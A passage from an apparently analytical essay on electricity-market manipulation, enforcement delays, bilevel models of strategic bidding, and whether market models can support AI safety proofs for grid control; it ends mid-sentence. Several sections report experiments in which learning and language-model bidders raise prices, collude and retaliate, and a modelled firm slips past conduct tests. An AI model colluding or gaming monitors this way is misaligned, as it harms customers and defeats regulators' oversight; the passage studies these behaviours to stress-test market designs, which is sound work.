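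The Austrian case is the closest to grid balancing. When the grid had too much power, the operator, APG, paid providers to absorb it. finanzen.at's *E-Control straft Unternehmen für überhöhten Regelstrom-Preis* (2026) reports that one provider raised its price to the maximum of €15,000/MWh, apparently to avoid being called on again. APG needed every provider, so it had to accept the offer and pay everyone that price, which added €5 million in costs in one day. According to *Millionenbetrug an österreichischer Strombörse* (Groll, 2026), the regulator concluded that the flexibility the provider had described did not exist, and APG had to rely on help from abroad. The penalty was not yet final in November 2026. It may deter a firm that weighs it against its own profit, but it is small compared with the cost to customers.

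Capping fines at a share of turnover can weaken penalties further, because a small trader can cause damage far exceeding its maximum fine when supply is tight. Ukraine's regulator fined a company about €22,000 for distorting balancing prices, the most it could impose under a cap of 10 per cent of the firm's annual wholesale turnover (Energy Community, 2025).

Punishment is usually slow. JP Morgan settled eight months after its last suspicious offers, but nearly three years after the first. The final ruling in NEK's case came more than seven years after its trades. In March 2026 Bulgaria's regulator fined two other companies for trades that ended in January 2021, as Vesti.bg's *КЕВР наложи санкции за над 108 000 евро на две компании* reports. FERC issued its order against American Efficient almost five years after opening the investigation.

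Courts sometimes reduce or annul fines for manipulation. In January 2025 France's regulator fined Danske Commodities €8 million and its owner, Equinor, €4 million over gas capacity auctions in 2019 and 2020, according to ACER. A court has since cut Danske Commodities' fine to €7 million and annulled Equinor's (Kristensen, 2026, *Dansk energihandler får historisk kæmpebøde (Rettet)*). A Bucharest court also annulled a fine of about €73 million against Tinmar Energy. HotNews.ro's *Reff & Asociații* (2026), an article by the company's lawyers, calls it the largest such fine in the EU.

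In the United States, JP Morgan, Constellation, Barclays and Green Plains all settled. Settlements return money sooner than a trial would, but give courts few chances to decide where aggressive bidding becomes fraud. Barclays settled five years after FERC first proposed a penalty (FERC, *Orders to Show Cause Proceedings*). FERC's position has weakened since a 2024 Supreme Court decision on another agency's in-house proceedings. That decision strengthened the energy company Total's objection to a FERC case pending since 2016, and the two sides settled in January 2025 (A&O Shearman, 2025, *Energy Company Settles Long-Running Dispute With FERC After Jarkesy Decision*).

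Detection works better than these delays suggest. Market monitors noticed JP Morgan's bidding within months, the Bulgarian exchange and ACER raised concerns about NEK, and APG itself reported the Austrian provider. Changing a market rule can then stop a strategy long before regulators impose a penalty, although JP Morgan switched to other strategies.

### Trading by algorithm

Since 2024, REMIT has required firms that trade by algorithm to test and monitor their systems, set trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. They must notify their national regulator and ACER that they trade this way, and the regulator can ask them to describe their strategies. Organisations that arrange trades must also watch for abuse. Fingrid (2025) cited this duty as the legal basis for monitoring its own markets.

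Regulators enforce these rules after manipulation has occurred. According to ACER's *REMIT breaches*, Spain's regulator fined Gesternova €6 million and Axpo Iberia €1.5 million for manipulating the intraday market in late 2022. Their methods included placing orders that were not genuine and "quote stuffing", which means flooding a market with orders.

FERC's scienter test may be difficult to apply to software that learns by trial and error. A bidding program that maximises profit could arrive at JP Morgan's strategy from daily payment reports without anyone planning it. FERC would then have to show what the owner knew or should have noticed. The European test would be easier to meet because it does not require proof of intent.

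### What a formal checker would need to know

Under FERC's definition, whether an offer is manipulation depends partly on the firm's intent and often on its positions in other markets. Two firms can submit identical offers in identical conditions, one to profit from a financial contract and the other because it misjudged the price. A test based only on the grid's physical state x, every offer b and every declared availability a cannot classify both correctly, however accurate the grid model is.

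The European definition does not require proof of intent, but a checker would still have to decide when a price is artificial. That requires estimating owners' costs and judging their reasons for an offer, which grid data may not show.

Some of these schemes involved physically impossible offers that a checker could catch. Kinect offered far more power than its wind farm could produce, the Austrian provider sold flexibility that did not exist, and the Michigan plant's declared run time did not match its equipment. An operator with verified data on each plant could reject such offers without deciding whether anyone had manipulated the market. JP Morgan's offers for Huntington Beach would have passed the same check, because those units could produce everything the firm offered.

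## Can a model of a profit-seeking producer stress-test dispatch rules?

JP Morgan found weaknesses in California ISO's software by trying out offers and studying the results. An operator can look for such weaknesses before it adopts a rule by calculating which offers would earn a firm the most under that rule and how those offers would affect the grid.

The usual tool is bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another. At the upper level, a firm chooses its offers to maximise its profit. At the lower level, the operator's dispatch calculation turns those offers into quantities and prices. This is a Stackelberg game, with the firm as leader because it moves first and can predict the operator's response.

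### The firm's problem and the operator's

In a market without line limits, the operator solves

minimise Σ bᵢgᵢ over all gᵢ, subject to Σ gᵢ = D and 0 ≤ gᵢ ≤ aᵢ,

where D is demand. The price, λ, is the amount by which the minimum cost would rise if demand rose by 1 MW. Firm A solves

maximise Σ (λ − cᵢ)gᵢ over its own bᵢ and aᵢ, subject to bᵢ ≤ C and 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ Kᵢ,

where the sum covers only its own units, cᵢ is running cost, C is the price cap and Kᵢ is true capacity. One more constraint links the two problems: the gᵢ and λ in the firm's profit must be a solution of the operator's problem. Without it, a solver could simply pick the price and quantities that suit firm A best.

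The standard way to handle this constraint is to replace the operator's problem with its optimality conditions. A feasible schedule is the cheapest one exactly when there are non-negative numbers μᵢ⁺ and μᵢ⁻ for each unit such that

bᵢ − λ + μᵢ⁺ − μᵢ⁻ = 0, μᵢ⁺(aᵢ − gᵢ) = 0 and μᵢ⁻gᵢ = 0.

These conditions restate the merit order. A unit that offered below the price runs at its full declared capacity and earns a margin of μᵢ⁺ over its offer. A unit that offered above the price stays idle, and a partly loaded unit sets the price.

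The result is a single problem called a mathematical program with equilibrium constraints (MPEC). Hobbs, Metzler and Pang (2000) used this approach in *Strategic gaming analysis for electric power systems* for firms bidding on a 30-node network. Their algorithm found a local optimum, a strategy that small changes could not improve, though a very different strategy might earn more.

A search for the global optimum has to deal with two kinds of product between unknowns. The first is in the optimality conditions. For each unit, a variable u that can only be 0 or 1 replaces μᵢ⁺(aᵢ − gᵢ) = 0 with

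aᵢ − gᵢ ≤ Mu and μᵢ⁺ ≤ M(1 − u),

where M is a large constant. If u is 0, the unit runs at full capacity, and if u is 1, its margin is zero. The condition on μᵢ⁻ works the same way.

The second product is the firm's revenue, λgᵢ. Strong duality, a theorem about linear programs, gives Σ bᵢgᵢ = λD − Σ aᵢμᵢ⁺ at the optimum. Combined with the optimality conditions, this means that

firm A's revenue = λD − Σ (bⱼgⱼ + aⱼμⱼ⁺), summed over its rivals' units.

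Firm A receives what customers pay minus what its rivals receive. The expression is linear because demand and the rivals' offers are fixed. At a price of £100 in the four-unit example, customers pay £15,000 and firm B receives £6,000, so firm A receives £9,000. Subtracting its running costs of £2,400 leaves £6,600.

*Pool Strategy of a Producer With Endogenous Formation of Locational Marginal Prices* (Ruiz and Conejo, 2009) uses this method to turn a producer's problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which commercial software can solve. The model covers several hours, network limits and uncertainty about rivals' offers. A later presentation, *Pool strategy of an electricity producer with endogenous formation of clearing prices* (Conejo and Ruiz, 2011), reports that the strategic producer earned more by producing less and could use congestion to increase its profit further.

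### How a small rule change shifts the best strategy

With the £150 cap, firm A's best plan is still to offer A2 at just under £100 and earn about £6,600 an hour. If it offers everything at the cap, C, it sells only 40 MW, all from A1, and earns £40(C − 20) an hour. This exceeds £6,600 once the cap is above £185.

Raising the cap from £184 to £186 therefore increases firm A's best profit by only £40, but it raises the price from about £100 to £186, so customers pay £27,900 an hour instead of £15,000. With a cap of £1,000, firm A earns £39,200 and customers pay £150,000. An operator that compared caps of £150 and £184 would have seen no difference, so it is unsafe to test a few settings and assume that the results change smoothly in between.

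Limits on offers can also lead a producer to manipulate something other than its prices. The £20 conduct threshold used earlier reduced firm A's profit from overpricing A2 to £3,000. But if the model also lets firm A choose its declared capacity, firm A can earn more by offering both units at cost and declaring that A2 can produce only 29 MW. The operator then needs P for the last megawatt, so the price is £100 and firm A earns £6,540. Every offer would pass the conduct test, but the grid would no longer be N-1 secure, because losing A1 or B would leave 11 MW of demand unserved.

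This plan earns far more than declaring the whole unit unavailable, and someone working through a few strategies by hand could easily miss it. A model that lets firms choose only their prices would miss it too. Among the studies that model withheld capacity directly, *Incentivizing Investment and Reliability* (2023) uses a leader-follower model to test whether paying for capacity in a separate market discourages physical withholding. The payments help only where they make the loss from withholding larger than the gain.

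### Searching for profit or for damage

A model that maximises profit tests the incentives the rules create, but several plans may be equally profitable. With the £150 cap, firm A can declare all 40 MW of A2, or only the 30 MW it expects to sell, and earn about £6,600 either way. The grid is N-1 secure under the first plan, but 10 MW short after a failure under the second. A solver that maximises only profit could return the first plan and falsely reassure the operator.

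An operator can instead model a firm that maximises harm, such as the demand left unserved after the worst single failure. Firm A does the most damage by withdrawing both units, which leaves 100 MW of demand unserved if B then fails. The test doesn't depend on motive, so it also covers mistakes and withdrawals like those in Australia. If a grid passes, nothing the firm can do within the model will break the security standard. But passing can be expensive, because it requires a lot of spare capacity that belongs to other owners.

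*Learning Active Constraints to Efficiently Solve Linear Bilevel Problems* (Prat and Chatzivasileiadis, 2020) notes that engineers also use bilevel models to study deliberate outages. A commercial strategy can closely resemble an attack. *Opportunities for Price Manipulation by Aggregators in Electricity Markets* (2016) examines aggregators that legally curtail their own output to move local prices, and finds that the mechanism resembles those in research on cyberattacks.

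A compromise is to maximise harm while requiring the firm to earn a minimum profit. In the four-unit example, the result depends heavily on that minimum:

| Firm A must earn at least (£ per hour) | Most damaging plan | Unserved after one failure (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Declare both units unavailable | 100 |
| 1,200 (its honest earnings) | Declare about 9 MW of A1 and none of A2 | 91 |
| 5,200 | Declare 40 MW of A1, offered at the £150 cap, and none of A2 | 60 |
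| About 6,600 (the most it can earn) | Declare all of A1 and 30 MW of A2, with A2 offered at just under £100 | 10 |

Requiring firm A to earn as much as it would by bidding honestly makes little difference, because the shortage pushes the price to the cap and the firm then earns a lot from a few megawatts. The last row is the best prediction of what a well-informed firm would do if it cared only about this market. A firm with financial contracts elsewhere might accept a lower profit here, as in the cases FERC brought against Constellation and Barclays. An operator that cannot see those contracts should set a low minimum profit or none.

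Harm can also mean higher costs. Rhodes, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Arbitrage Optimization for Market Monitoring in Gas and Electricity Transmission Networks*, proved that a linear program can identify generators that can raise the cost of dispatch without limit. In effect, the program extends the pivotal supplier test to a network by checking whether the rest of the system could serve all demand, within the network's limits, if those generators produced nothing. Firm A fails this test, while B and P pass. A separate owner of A2 would also pass, as it did under the residual supply index, so the test catches only the most extreme market power.

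### Getting past a market monitor

Rhodes and colleagues also used a profit-maximising model to test market monitoring. The modelled firm owns gas-fired generators and bids in both the gas and electricity markets. It maximises its combined profit while ensuring that its electricity offers do not trigger the conduct and impact tests. In the model, an offer fails the conduct test if it is at least four times the generator's reference level or at least $100/MWh above it.

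In a small example, one company owns two generators at different points on a three-node grid, and both buy gas from the same pipeline. The company raises generator 1's gas bid from $3.50 to $3.60 per million British thermal units and requests 26 units of gas for it instead of 19. The pipeline can then deliver only 14 of the 19 units requested for generator 2. Generator 2 produces less electricity, which raises the price at its location because the lines into the area are full.

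| | Combined profit of the two generators ($) |
|---|---|
| Normal gas bids | −2,644 |
| Generator 1 buys extra gas | 292 |
| Generator 1 also offers its electricity at $80/MWh | 65,867 |

In the last case, the electricity price at generator 2 reaches $150/MWh. With a reference level of $22.50, an offer would have to reach $90 to fail the conduct test, so the operator would not intervene. The company has in effect withheld part of generator 2's capacity without making a false declaration, because the generator really is short of gas. An operator that watched only the electricity market would probably treat the lost capacity as an ordinary fuel shortage.

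Rhodes and colleagues also joined a 14-node grid to an 11-node gas network. Coordinated bidding by pairs of generators raised electricity prices from $25/MWh to either $30 or $40/MWh, but the bids were hard to recognise as anti-competitive. Both sets of results come from simulated networks, so they show a weakness in the tests, but not that any company has exploited it.

### From a found strategy to a proven limit

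A single damaging strategy proves that a rule has a weakness, however thorough the search was, because the operator can confirm the result by entering the offers into its own software. A failed search proves much less. In the gas and electricity model, for example, the equations for gas flow are too complex for an exact solution, so Rhodes and colleagues had to use a heuristic search. Two runs of the same problem on the small network, from different starting points, found profits of $94,200 and $103,200. There may be a better strategy that neither run found.

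A guarantee needs an upper bound that covers every possible strategy. A crude one is easy to calculate. Firm A can sell at most 100 MW at no more than £150, so it cannot earn more than £12,200. This bound is valid but nearly twice the true maximum of £6,600, so it is too loose to prove a true claim such as "firm A can never earn more than £7,000".

Mixed-integer solvers track both the profit from the best strategy found so far and an upper bound on the profit from any strategy they have not ruled out. They stop when the two meet. If the operator stops the solver early, the upper bound is still valid, provided that the constant M is large enough.

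If M is too small, the model excludes strategies the firm could use. Suppose the cap in the four-unit example is £1,000 and M is 500. Then B's margin in the model cannot exceed £500, so the price cannot exceed £530. The solver would report a maximum profit of £20,400, although firm A could earn £39,200.

Conejo and Ruiz set M at roughly a hundred times the corresponding value under honest offers. Prat and Chatzivasileiadis used ten times the largest value in a sample of cases, and warned that too large an M causes numerical errors. Both choices are sensible for finding strategies, but neither proves that M is large enough. In *There's no free lunch*, Kleinert, Labbe and colleagues (2020) showed that one natural way of verifying M is as hard as solving the original bilevel problem.

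A valid M may still be easy to find in particular cases. In a market with one price and no negative offers, no margin can exceed the cap, so the cap is a valid M for the margins. This argument does not hold in a congested network, where a local price can be higher than every offer, as in the gas example. *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (2023) points out that the hardness results do not rule out an efficient way to calculate a valid M, although that M might be much larger than necessary. The decomposition method in *A New Computational Approach for Solving Linear Bilevel Programs* (2022) does not use M and guarantees the optimum under stated assumptions.

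In *Strategic Bidding for Producers in Nodal Electricity Markets*, Ghamkhari, Sadeghi-Mobarakeh and Mohsenian-Rad (2016) replaced the producer's problem with a convex relaxation, an easier problem that allows every original strategy and some impossible ones. Its maximum is therefore a proven upper bound on the producer's profit. They used the result to find a feasible strategy, which earned at least 96 per cent of the true maximum in their tests with different numbers of scenarios. A bound on profit does not limit harm, so an operator would need a similar bound on unserved demand to certify security.

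### How large a grid can the method handle?

Solution times depend on the number of hours and scenarios as well as the size of the network.

| Model | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conejo and Ruiz | 24 nodes, 24 hours | Solved in 7.5 minutes |
| Ghamkhari and colleagues | 30 nodes, 4 hours, 10 scenarios | Mixed-integer method unfinished after three days in two of six cases; their own method took at most 21 minutes |
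| Prat and Chatzivasileiadis | 1,354 nodes, 1 hour | Mixed-integer method took 29 seconds on average |
| Prat and Chatzivasileiadis | 2,869 nodes, 1 hour | Mixed-integer method unfinished after 15 minutes in 64% of cases |

The encouraging results on larger networks come from tests in which only one generator behaved strategically, and it chose a single price for a single hour. Prat and Chatzivasileiadis also trained decision trees to predict which limits would bind in the dispatch, which cut the solution time for the largest network to about five seconds. On that network, the basic versions failed to find a usable answer in 9–22 per cent of cases, and the best refined version failed in 0.3 per cent. No version guarantees that its answer is the best, so they are useful for finding weaknesses but not for ruling them out.

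*Optimizing Bidding Curves for Renewable Energy in Two-Settlement Electricity Markets* (2025) reports that relaxing a bilevel problem to a linear program makes it efficient to solve on a 1,576-node model of New York's grid. The paper models offers from renewable producers with prices fixed in advance, so its result is evidence about computing speed and does not test manipulation at that scale.

### Where the method breaks down

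Replacing the dispatch with its optimality conditions works only if the dispatch problem is convex. Real operators also decide which plants to switch on (unit commitment). These on-or-off decisions make the problem non-convex, so the conditions no longer identify the cheapest schedule.

Letting the model switch plants partly on can make a strategy look better or worse than it is. Suppose P cannot run below 40 MW, and firm A again declares only 29 MW of A2. The relaxed model runs P at 1 MW, sets the price at £100 and predicts a profit of £6,540. In reality P must produce 40 MW, which displaces all of A2's output and reduces B's to 50 MW. B then sets the price at £30, and firm A earns only £600.

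The error can also go the other way. In an earlier example, firm P falsely declared a minimum output of 40 MW, which raised running costs by £1,800 an hour. The relaxed model would run P at the 10 MW the operator needed, so the false minimum would appear harmless. *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* (2025) explains that, in general, relaxing the inner problem neither relaxes nor restricts the bilevel problem. The relaxed answer is therefore not a valid upper or lower bound. This gap is serious because JP Morgan's most profitable strategies depended on how the software committed its plants.

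Some methods handle commitment. *Analyzing the Impact of Strategic Bidding on the Reserve Capacity* (2025) describes an iterative algorithm that stops within a preset error, though it requires complex derivations. *Imperfect Competition in Markets for Short-Circuit Current Services* (2025) combines the dispatch problem with its dual to study strategic offers for a service that helps protect the grid.

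The full equations for alternating current are also non-convex. Most bilevel models use the simplified equations, so they cannot find a strategy that exploits a voltage limit, and they may find one that would fail on the real network. An operator can test a strategy with the full equations, but this test cannot confirm that an upper bound from the simplified model still holds.

An AI controller may be easier to test if it is a trained neural network with a fixed response to each set of offers, because the modeller can write that response directly as constraints instead of using optimality conditions. But the network might be too large for this to be practical, and the model would still need the market's pricing rule to calculate the firm's profit.

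Finally, a model with one strategic firm holds its rivals' offers fixed. In the £150 case, overpricing A2 earns firm A slightly more than falsely declaring only 29 MW, so the model's solution is the plan that keeps the grid secure. But if firm P reacts to the false declaration by asking £150, firm A earns £10,990 from declaring falsely, which makes the more damaging plan more profitable than overpricing. Finding that plan requires a model in which both firms respond to each other, which means solving for an equilibrium instead of optimizing one firm's profit alone.

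## Can a market model serve as the world model in a safety proof?

When every firm adjusts to its rivals, economists usually predict a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no firm can earn more by changing only its own. In one equilibrium of the four-unit example, firm A prices A2 at just under £100 while B and P offer at cost. In another, firm B asks just under £100 and firm A offers everything at cost. B then sells 50 MW and earns £3,500 an hour, compared with £600 from an honest offer. Firm A earns £7,200, more than the £6,600 it makes by raising the price itself. Each firm would rather the other raised the price, and the theory doesn't determine which one will.

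Whether the model predicts a secure grid can also depend on the assumed order of moves. Falsely declaring only 29 MW of A2, which leaves the grid insecure, earns firm A more than overpricing only if P responds by asking £150. P can respond this way if firm A must declare its availability before anyone submits prices. If the firms choose everything at once, the false declaration and the £150 price are no longer an equilibrium, because with P asking £150, firm A could earn £110 more by offering 30 MW of A2 at just under £150.

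### Quantities and offer curves

In a Cournot model, each firm chooses how much to produce and the price settles where customers will buy the total. The most profitable quantity satisfies p − c = q/|D′|, which is Sheffrin's condition with the rivals' response to price, S′, set to zero. Only customers limit the markup, so the prediction depends heavily on how strongly they respond. Suppose demand in the four-unit example is 150 MW at £40 and falls steadily as the price rises:

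| Fall in demand for each £1 rise (MW) | Cournot price (£/MWh) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 57.50 |
| 1 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 122.50 |
| Less than about 0.37 | 150 (the cap) |

Honest offers would give £40 in every row. Most customers on a real grid barely respond to price within five minutes, so the model would often predict a price at the cap. Many divisions of output between the firms are then equilibria, so the model no longer predicts which plants run. Forward contracts also change the predicted price. In the £80 case, it falls to about £67 if firm A has already sold 60 MW at a fixed price, and the operator may not know about that sale.

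Real generators submit price-quantity curves rather than single quantities. Supply function equilibrium, which Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, calls the canonical framework for these auctions, goes back to a 1989 paper by Klemperer and Meyer. Each firm picks a curve Sᵢ(p) that is its best response whatever demand turns out to be. Sheffrin's condition must therefore hold at every price:

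Sᵢ(p) = (p − cᵢ)(S₋ᵢ′(p) − D′(p)),

where S₋ᵢ is the rivals' combined supply.

In a simple example, two identical firms each have 100 MW at a cost of £30 and face demand that does not respond to price. If both use the same curve, the condition becomes S = (p − 30)S′, and every straight line S = k(p − 30) solves it. When demand is 100 MW, each firm sells 50 MW at a price of 30 + 50/k. That is £40 if k is 5 and £130 if k is 0.5, and both are equilibria. Overpricing is less profitable against a rival that adds more output when the price rises, and each firm's best response is to match its rival's slope.

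Extra assumptions can narrow the range. If demand might occasionally use up all 200 MW and the cap is £150, only the curve that reaches the cap exactly at full output remains. A firm could gain by raising the price of its last megawatts once its rival had run out if the curve reached full output below the cap, and by undercutting its rival if the curve reached the cap before full output. The price at 100 MW of demand is then £90. This answer is precise, but it relies on both firms having worked out the same curve.

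### Simulated bidders

Agent-based simulation does not assume an equilibrium. Each firm is a separate program that submits offers, receives the resulting profit and adjusts its next offers. In *PowerMarketJax*, Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained such bidders by reinforcement learning on five kinds of electricity market, using two learning algorithms, each with and without a shared neural network.

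In a day-ahead market with 66 generators on a simplified British grid, all four versions learned to bid at about 1.5 times cost. In the real-time balancing market on the same grid, one version ended at 1.04 times cost and the others at 1.24 to 1.40. The generators, demand and rules were the same for all four, so the learning method alone moved the markup from 4 to as much as 40 per cent. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the learned strategies as predictions of real participants or as equilibria. They see the simulations as a way to stress-test market designs, and the evidence supports that use much better.

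Language models can also act as bidders, and their behaviour depends on their instructions. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language-model sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level without communication or any hint to coordinate. How far above that level they went depended on seemingly innocuous wording in the prompt. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded more when they could exchange messages or were under pressure to raise profits, and less under regulatory oversight. These experiments used simple markets with no network, and the 2025 ones used models that are now well out of date, so they are poor evidence of what a generator's software would offer. They do suggest that an operator could not predict those offers without knowing the prompt.

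### How well do the models fit real bids?

*Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) is the closest test. It compared firms' hourly offers in Texas with the offers that would have maximised their profit given their costs. Firms with a lot to sell came close to the profit-maximising offers. Smaller firms submitted offer curves that were much too steep, asking such high prices for additional output that they missed profitable sales.

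The working-paper version of *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets* reports that transmission limits, collusion and the costs of adjusting output could not explain these departures. Hortacsu and Puller think the stakes were too low for small firms to invest in sophisticated bidding. Small firms improved over time, but in the meantime their offers left cheaper plants partly idle, which raised the cost of production.

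A follow-up paper, *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019), replaced the equilibrium assumption with a cognitive hierarchy, in which firms differ in how many steps ahead they reason about their rivals. According to a summary by Hortaçsu, sophistication rose with firm size and was related to managers' education. This model describes the Texas market better, but an operator using it would need to estimate each firm's sophistication, and re-estimate it when the firm hired a new trader or bought new software.

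Evidence from other markets supports the general direction of the theory. *Strategic Bidding in a Multi-Unit Auction* found evidence of strategic bid increases in the daily auction in England and Wales. *Strategic bidding in multi‐unit auctions with capacity constrained bidders* found that a simple auction model was consistent with bids in New York's capacity market.

A market model that fits well on average is good enough for estimating what market power costs customers, but a safety proof fails if a single firm makes an offer outside the model at the wrong moment. The Texas evidence is encouraging about the firms that can do the most damage, but it also shows that many firms do not maximise profit, so a world model that allowed only profit-maximising offers would have excluded behaviour that occurred regularly.

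### Do learning bidders collude?

Tacit collusion means that firms keep prices high without an agreement, usually because each expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them. High prices alone do not prove collusion, since a firm behind a congested line can charge a lot without anyone's cooperation. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) tried to distinguish collusion from this kind of pricing power in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*. They trained four learning generators on a seven-node grid in 18 versions of the market, then studied the three most suspicious versions more closely.

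Seredyński and Tsaousoglou first forced one generator to maximise its immediate profit for a while. In two of the three cases, both with low demand, rivals responded by cutting their offers, which reduced that generator's profit, and later went back to their old offers. In these cases, a generator earned more at first by maximising immediate profit, but if the generators then kept taking turns to do so, they generally ended up earning less than before. The third case showed neither pattern, and the researchers attributed its high prices to the network.

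The main objection comes from their own results. When they retrained the generators with almost no memory or weight on future profit, the retaliation disappeared but the offers did not consistently fall. Much of the high price in all three cases therefore seems to come from ordinary market power. The training conditions also made collusion easier. Demand and costs stayed fixed for 100,000 rounds, which would take almost a year in a five-minute market. During training, the part of the algorithm that evaluates each generator's offers could use information about the whole market, which rival companies would not normally share.

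Pan and colleagues' bidders trained without shared evaluation and missed large joint gains. In the market for reserves, one generator could earn at most £0.08 million a day more by raising its own reserve price. If all 66 generators had raised theirs to £150/MWh together, they would have earned an extra £9.05 million a day. The learned strategies earned only £0.56–3.69 million more than honest offers. This study differs from Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's in many ways, including the number of firms, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of shared training. The comparison still makes collusion look less automatic than Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's two positive cases suggest.

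Evidence from a working market points to a different risk, that competitors buy the same software. Eschenbaum studied large batteries in Australia, where two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software is known. The study estimated what each battery's stored energy was worth, then re-ran the market with some of the overpriced capacity offered at a price the operator would have accepted. In the evening peak, batteries passed up profitable sales that would have reduced the profits of other companies' batteries using the same software.

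This happened only where one provider's software controlled more than about 30 per cent of the battery capacity priced close to the market price. Eschenbaum put the cost to consumers at roughly $5.5 million a year, which is small for a national market. The real groups explained the bids better than any of 500 comparison groups of batteries with different providers. But this is one study, and Eschenbaum inferred the motive from bids and an estimated value of storage, without access to the software's code. The effect could also come from the provider's design rather than from anything the software learned.

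If companies retaliate against rivals, today's offers would depend on what those rivals did last week, and a world model based only on current demand and costs would miss this. Two companies that look independent but share software may change their offers in the same five minutes, so modeling each owner separately is not always right.

### A scale for world models, and an alternative

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0, where there is no world model, to 5, where the proof holds in every possible world and needs no model. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. Level 2 covers machine-learned models of cause and effect that people can test against their own. At level 3, experts have fully audited the causal models and their probabilities, and at level 4 there is a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical laws. Market models would fall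 roughly as follows:

| Model of the owners | Predictions from the same grid data | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| Cournot | Usually one price, very sensitive to the assumed demand response | 3, if audited |
| Supply function equilibrium | Often a range of prices | 3, if audited |
| Learning bidders | One for each algorithm and training run | 1 |
| Language-model bidders | Varies with the model and the prompt | 1 |
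| Any offer the plants can physically meet | A set, with no probabilities | Close to 5 |

To reach level 3, someone would have to supply an equation and also probabilities for costs, contracts and which equilibrium the firms play. An audit reveals assumptions but does not make them true. No model of profit-seeking can reach level 4, because physical laws do not determine what price an owner will ask for its power.

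The last row uses nondeterminism, which Dalrymple and colleagues suggest because they doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. The world model includes a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must prove that the specification holds for every combination of these behaviours. They also allow different levels of detail within one system, so an operator could use detailed physics for the lines and just a set of possible behaviours for the owners.

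With this approach, nobody has to predict what the owners will do, but the operator has to pay for protection against behaviour that may never happen. Let K be the market's total capacity, W the most that owners may withdraw, F the largest unit and D demand. To meet demand after one further failure, the operator needs enough capacity of its own, R, that K − W + R − F ≥ D. In the four-unit example, K is 210 MW, F is 60 MW and D is 150 MW, so R must be at least W, assuming that none of the operator's own units is larger than 60 MW.

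| What the owners may withdraw | Operator's own capacity needed (MW) |
|---|---|
| At most 40 MW | 40 |
| Everything belonging to any one firm | 100 |
| As above, or everything belonging to B and P together | 110 |
| Everything | 210 |

If standby capacity costs £10 per megawatt each hour, covering any one firm's withdrawal costs £1,000 an hour and covering 40 MW costs £400. Customers pay £6,000 an hour for energy when offers are honest, so the choice of set substantially affects the total cost. The third row would apply if B and P used the same bidding software. The method requires the last row if every firm may withdraw all its capacity and the verifier checks every combination. The operator would then need to own enough plant to run the grid alone.

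The 40 MW limit needs a justification. Past records cannot provide one, because a firm that has never withdrawn more than 40 MW may still do so. An assumption about profit does little to justify it either, since firm A could withdraw about 91 MW and still earn as much as it does by behaving honestly. Direct control of some of the plants would be a firmer basis. To ensure that no single firm could withdraw more than 40 MW, the operator would need to control 60 MW of firm A's capacity, 20 MW of B's and 10 MW of P's.

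A sensible approach would be to prove security against a set of withdrawals and use equilibrium models only to estimate what the market will cost. If the equilibrium model is wrong, the operator overspends, but the proof still holds.

### SAGEflex's agents cooperate

SAGEflex, which ran from February 2025 to May 2026, was the grid project in ARIA's programme that came closest to these questions. According to University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, the project would produce rigorous safety specifications, a series of test problems and a software platform for multi-agent learning. University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* says the team would also connect the platform to ARIA's planned "gatekeeper", a system meant to safeguard other AI systems, and help work out what the gatekeeper needed to do.

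Its main published method is GradMAP (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026), which trains a separate neural network for each of 1,000 homes, each with a battery, a heat pump or a small generator. Once trained, each network acts only on local observations, without communicating with the others. The networks do not compete, because they are trained together to minimise the total cost of all the homes. Zhou and colleagues call this a "cooperative setting". They take electricity prices as given and leave aside profit-sharing, market design and baselines.

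This is a reasonable model of an aggregator that controls every device, and the results are impressive as engineering. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation. However, the method does not prove safety, because it penalises voltage violations during training instead of ruling them out. On one test day, training with network information reduced the highest voltage from 8.6 to about 6 per cent above nominal, which still exceeded the 5 per cent limit.

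Similar devices can behave very differently when each owner pursues its own profit. Pan and colleagues simulated a local market in which 24 competing aggregators sold battery flexibility to a network operator. The aggregators learned to schedule charging that added to the load on a congested line, so the operator had to buy more relief, and had to buy it in 18.7 per cent of periods, up from 5.0 per cent. When the operator excluded the extra charging from the baseline, both its purchases and the aggregators' profits fell sharply.

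## What happens to a guarantee when participants adapt to the controller?

In Pan and colleagues' local market, the operator's payments for relief caused extra load, so charging records from before the payments began would not have predicted it. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976).

Lucas was writing about the models governments used to compare economic policies. Economists estimated how people and firms had behaved in the past, then simulated a new policy as if that behaviour would stay the same. Lucas objected that people choose their behaviour partly in response to policy, so a new policy changes the relations the economists estimated. In one of his examples, firms produce more when prices are higher than they expected. If inflation is usually 2 per cent, output will be higher in the occasional year of 4 per cent,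 and the data will show a stable trade-off between inflation and output. But if the government makes 4 per cent permanent, firms come to expect it and the extra output disappears.

The estimated relation can forecast well until the policy changes, so Lucas argued that accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can compare policies. Similarly, a model might accurately predict tomorrow's offers under the present operator and still be useless for certifying a new controller. Lucas proposed estimating how behaviour depends on the policy itself. On a grid, this means estimating the owners' response, β, in d = β(π, x, z).

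### Models that change their own data

Machine-learning researchers study the same feedback under the name performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a route planner whose recommended road becomes congested because so many drivers take it.

Let θ be the deployed model and D(θ) the distribution of the data that appear once it is in use. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it helps to produce:

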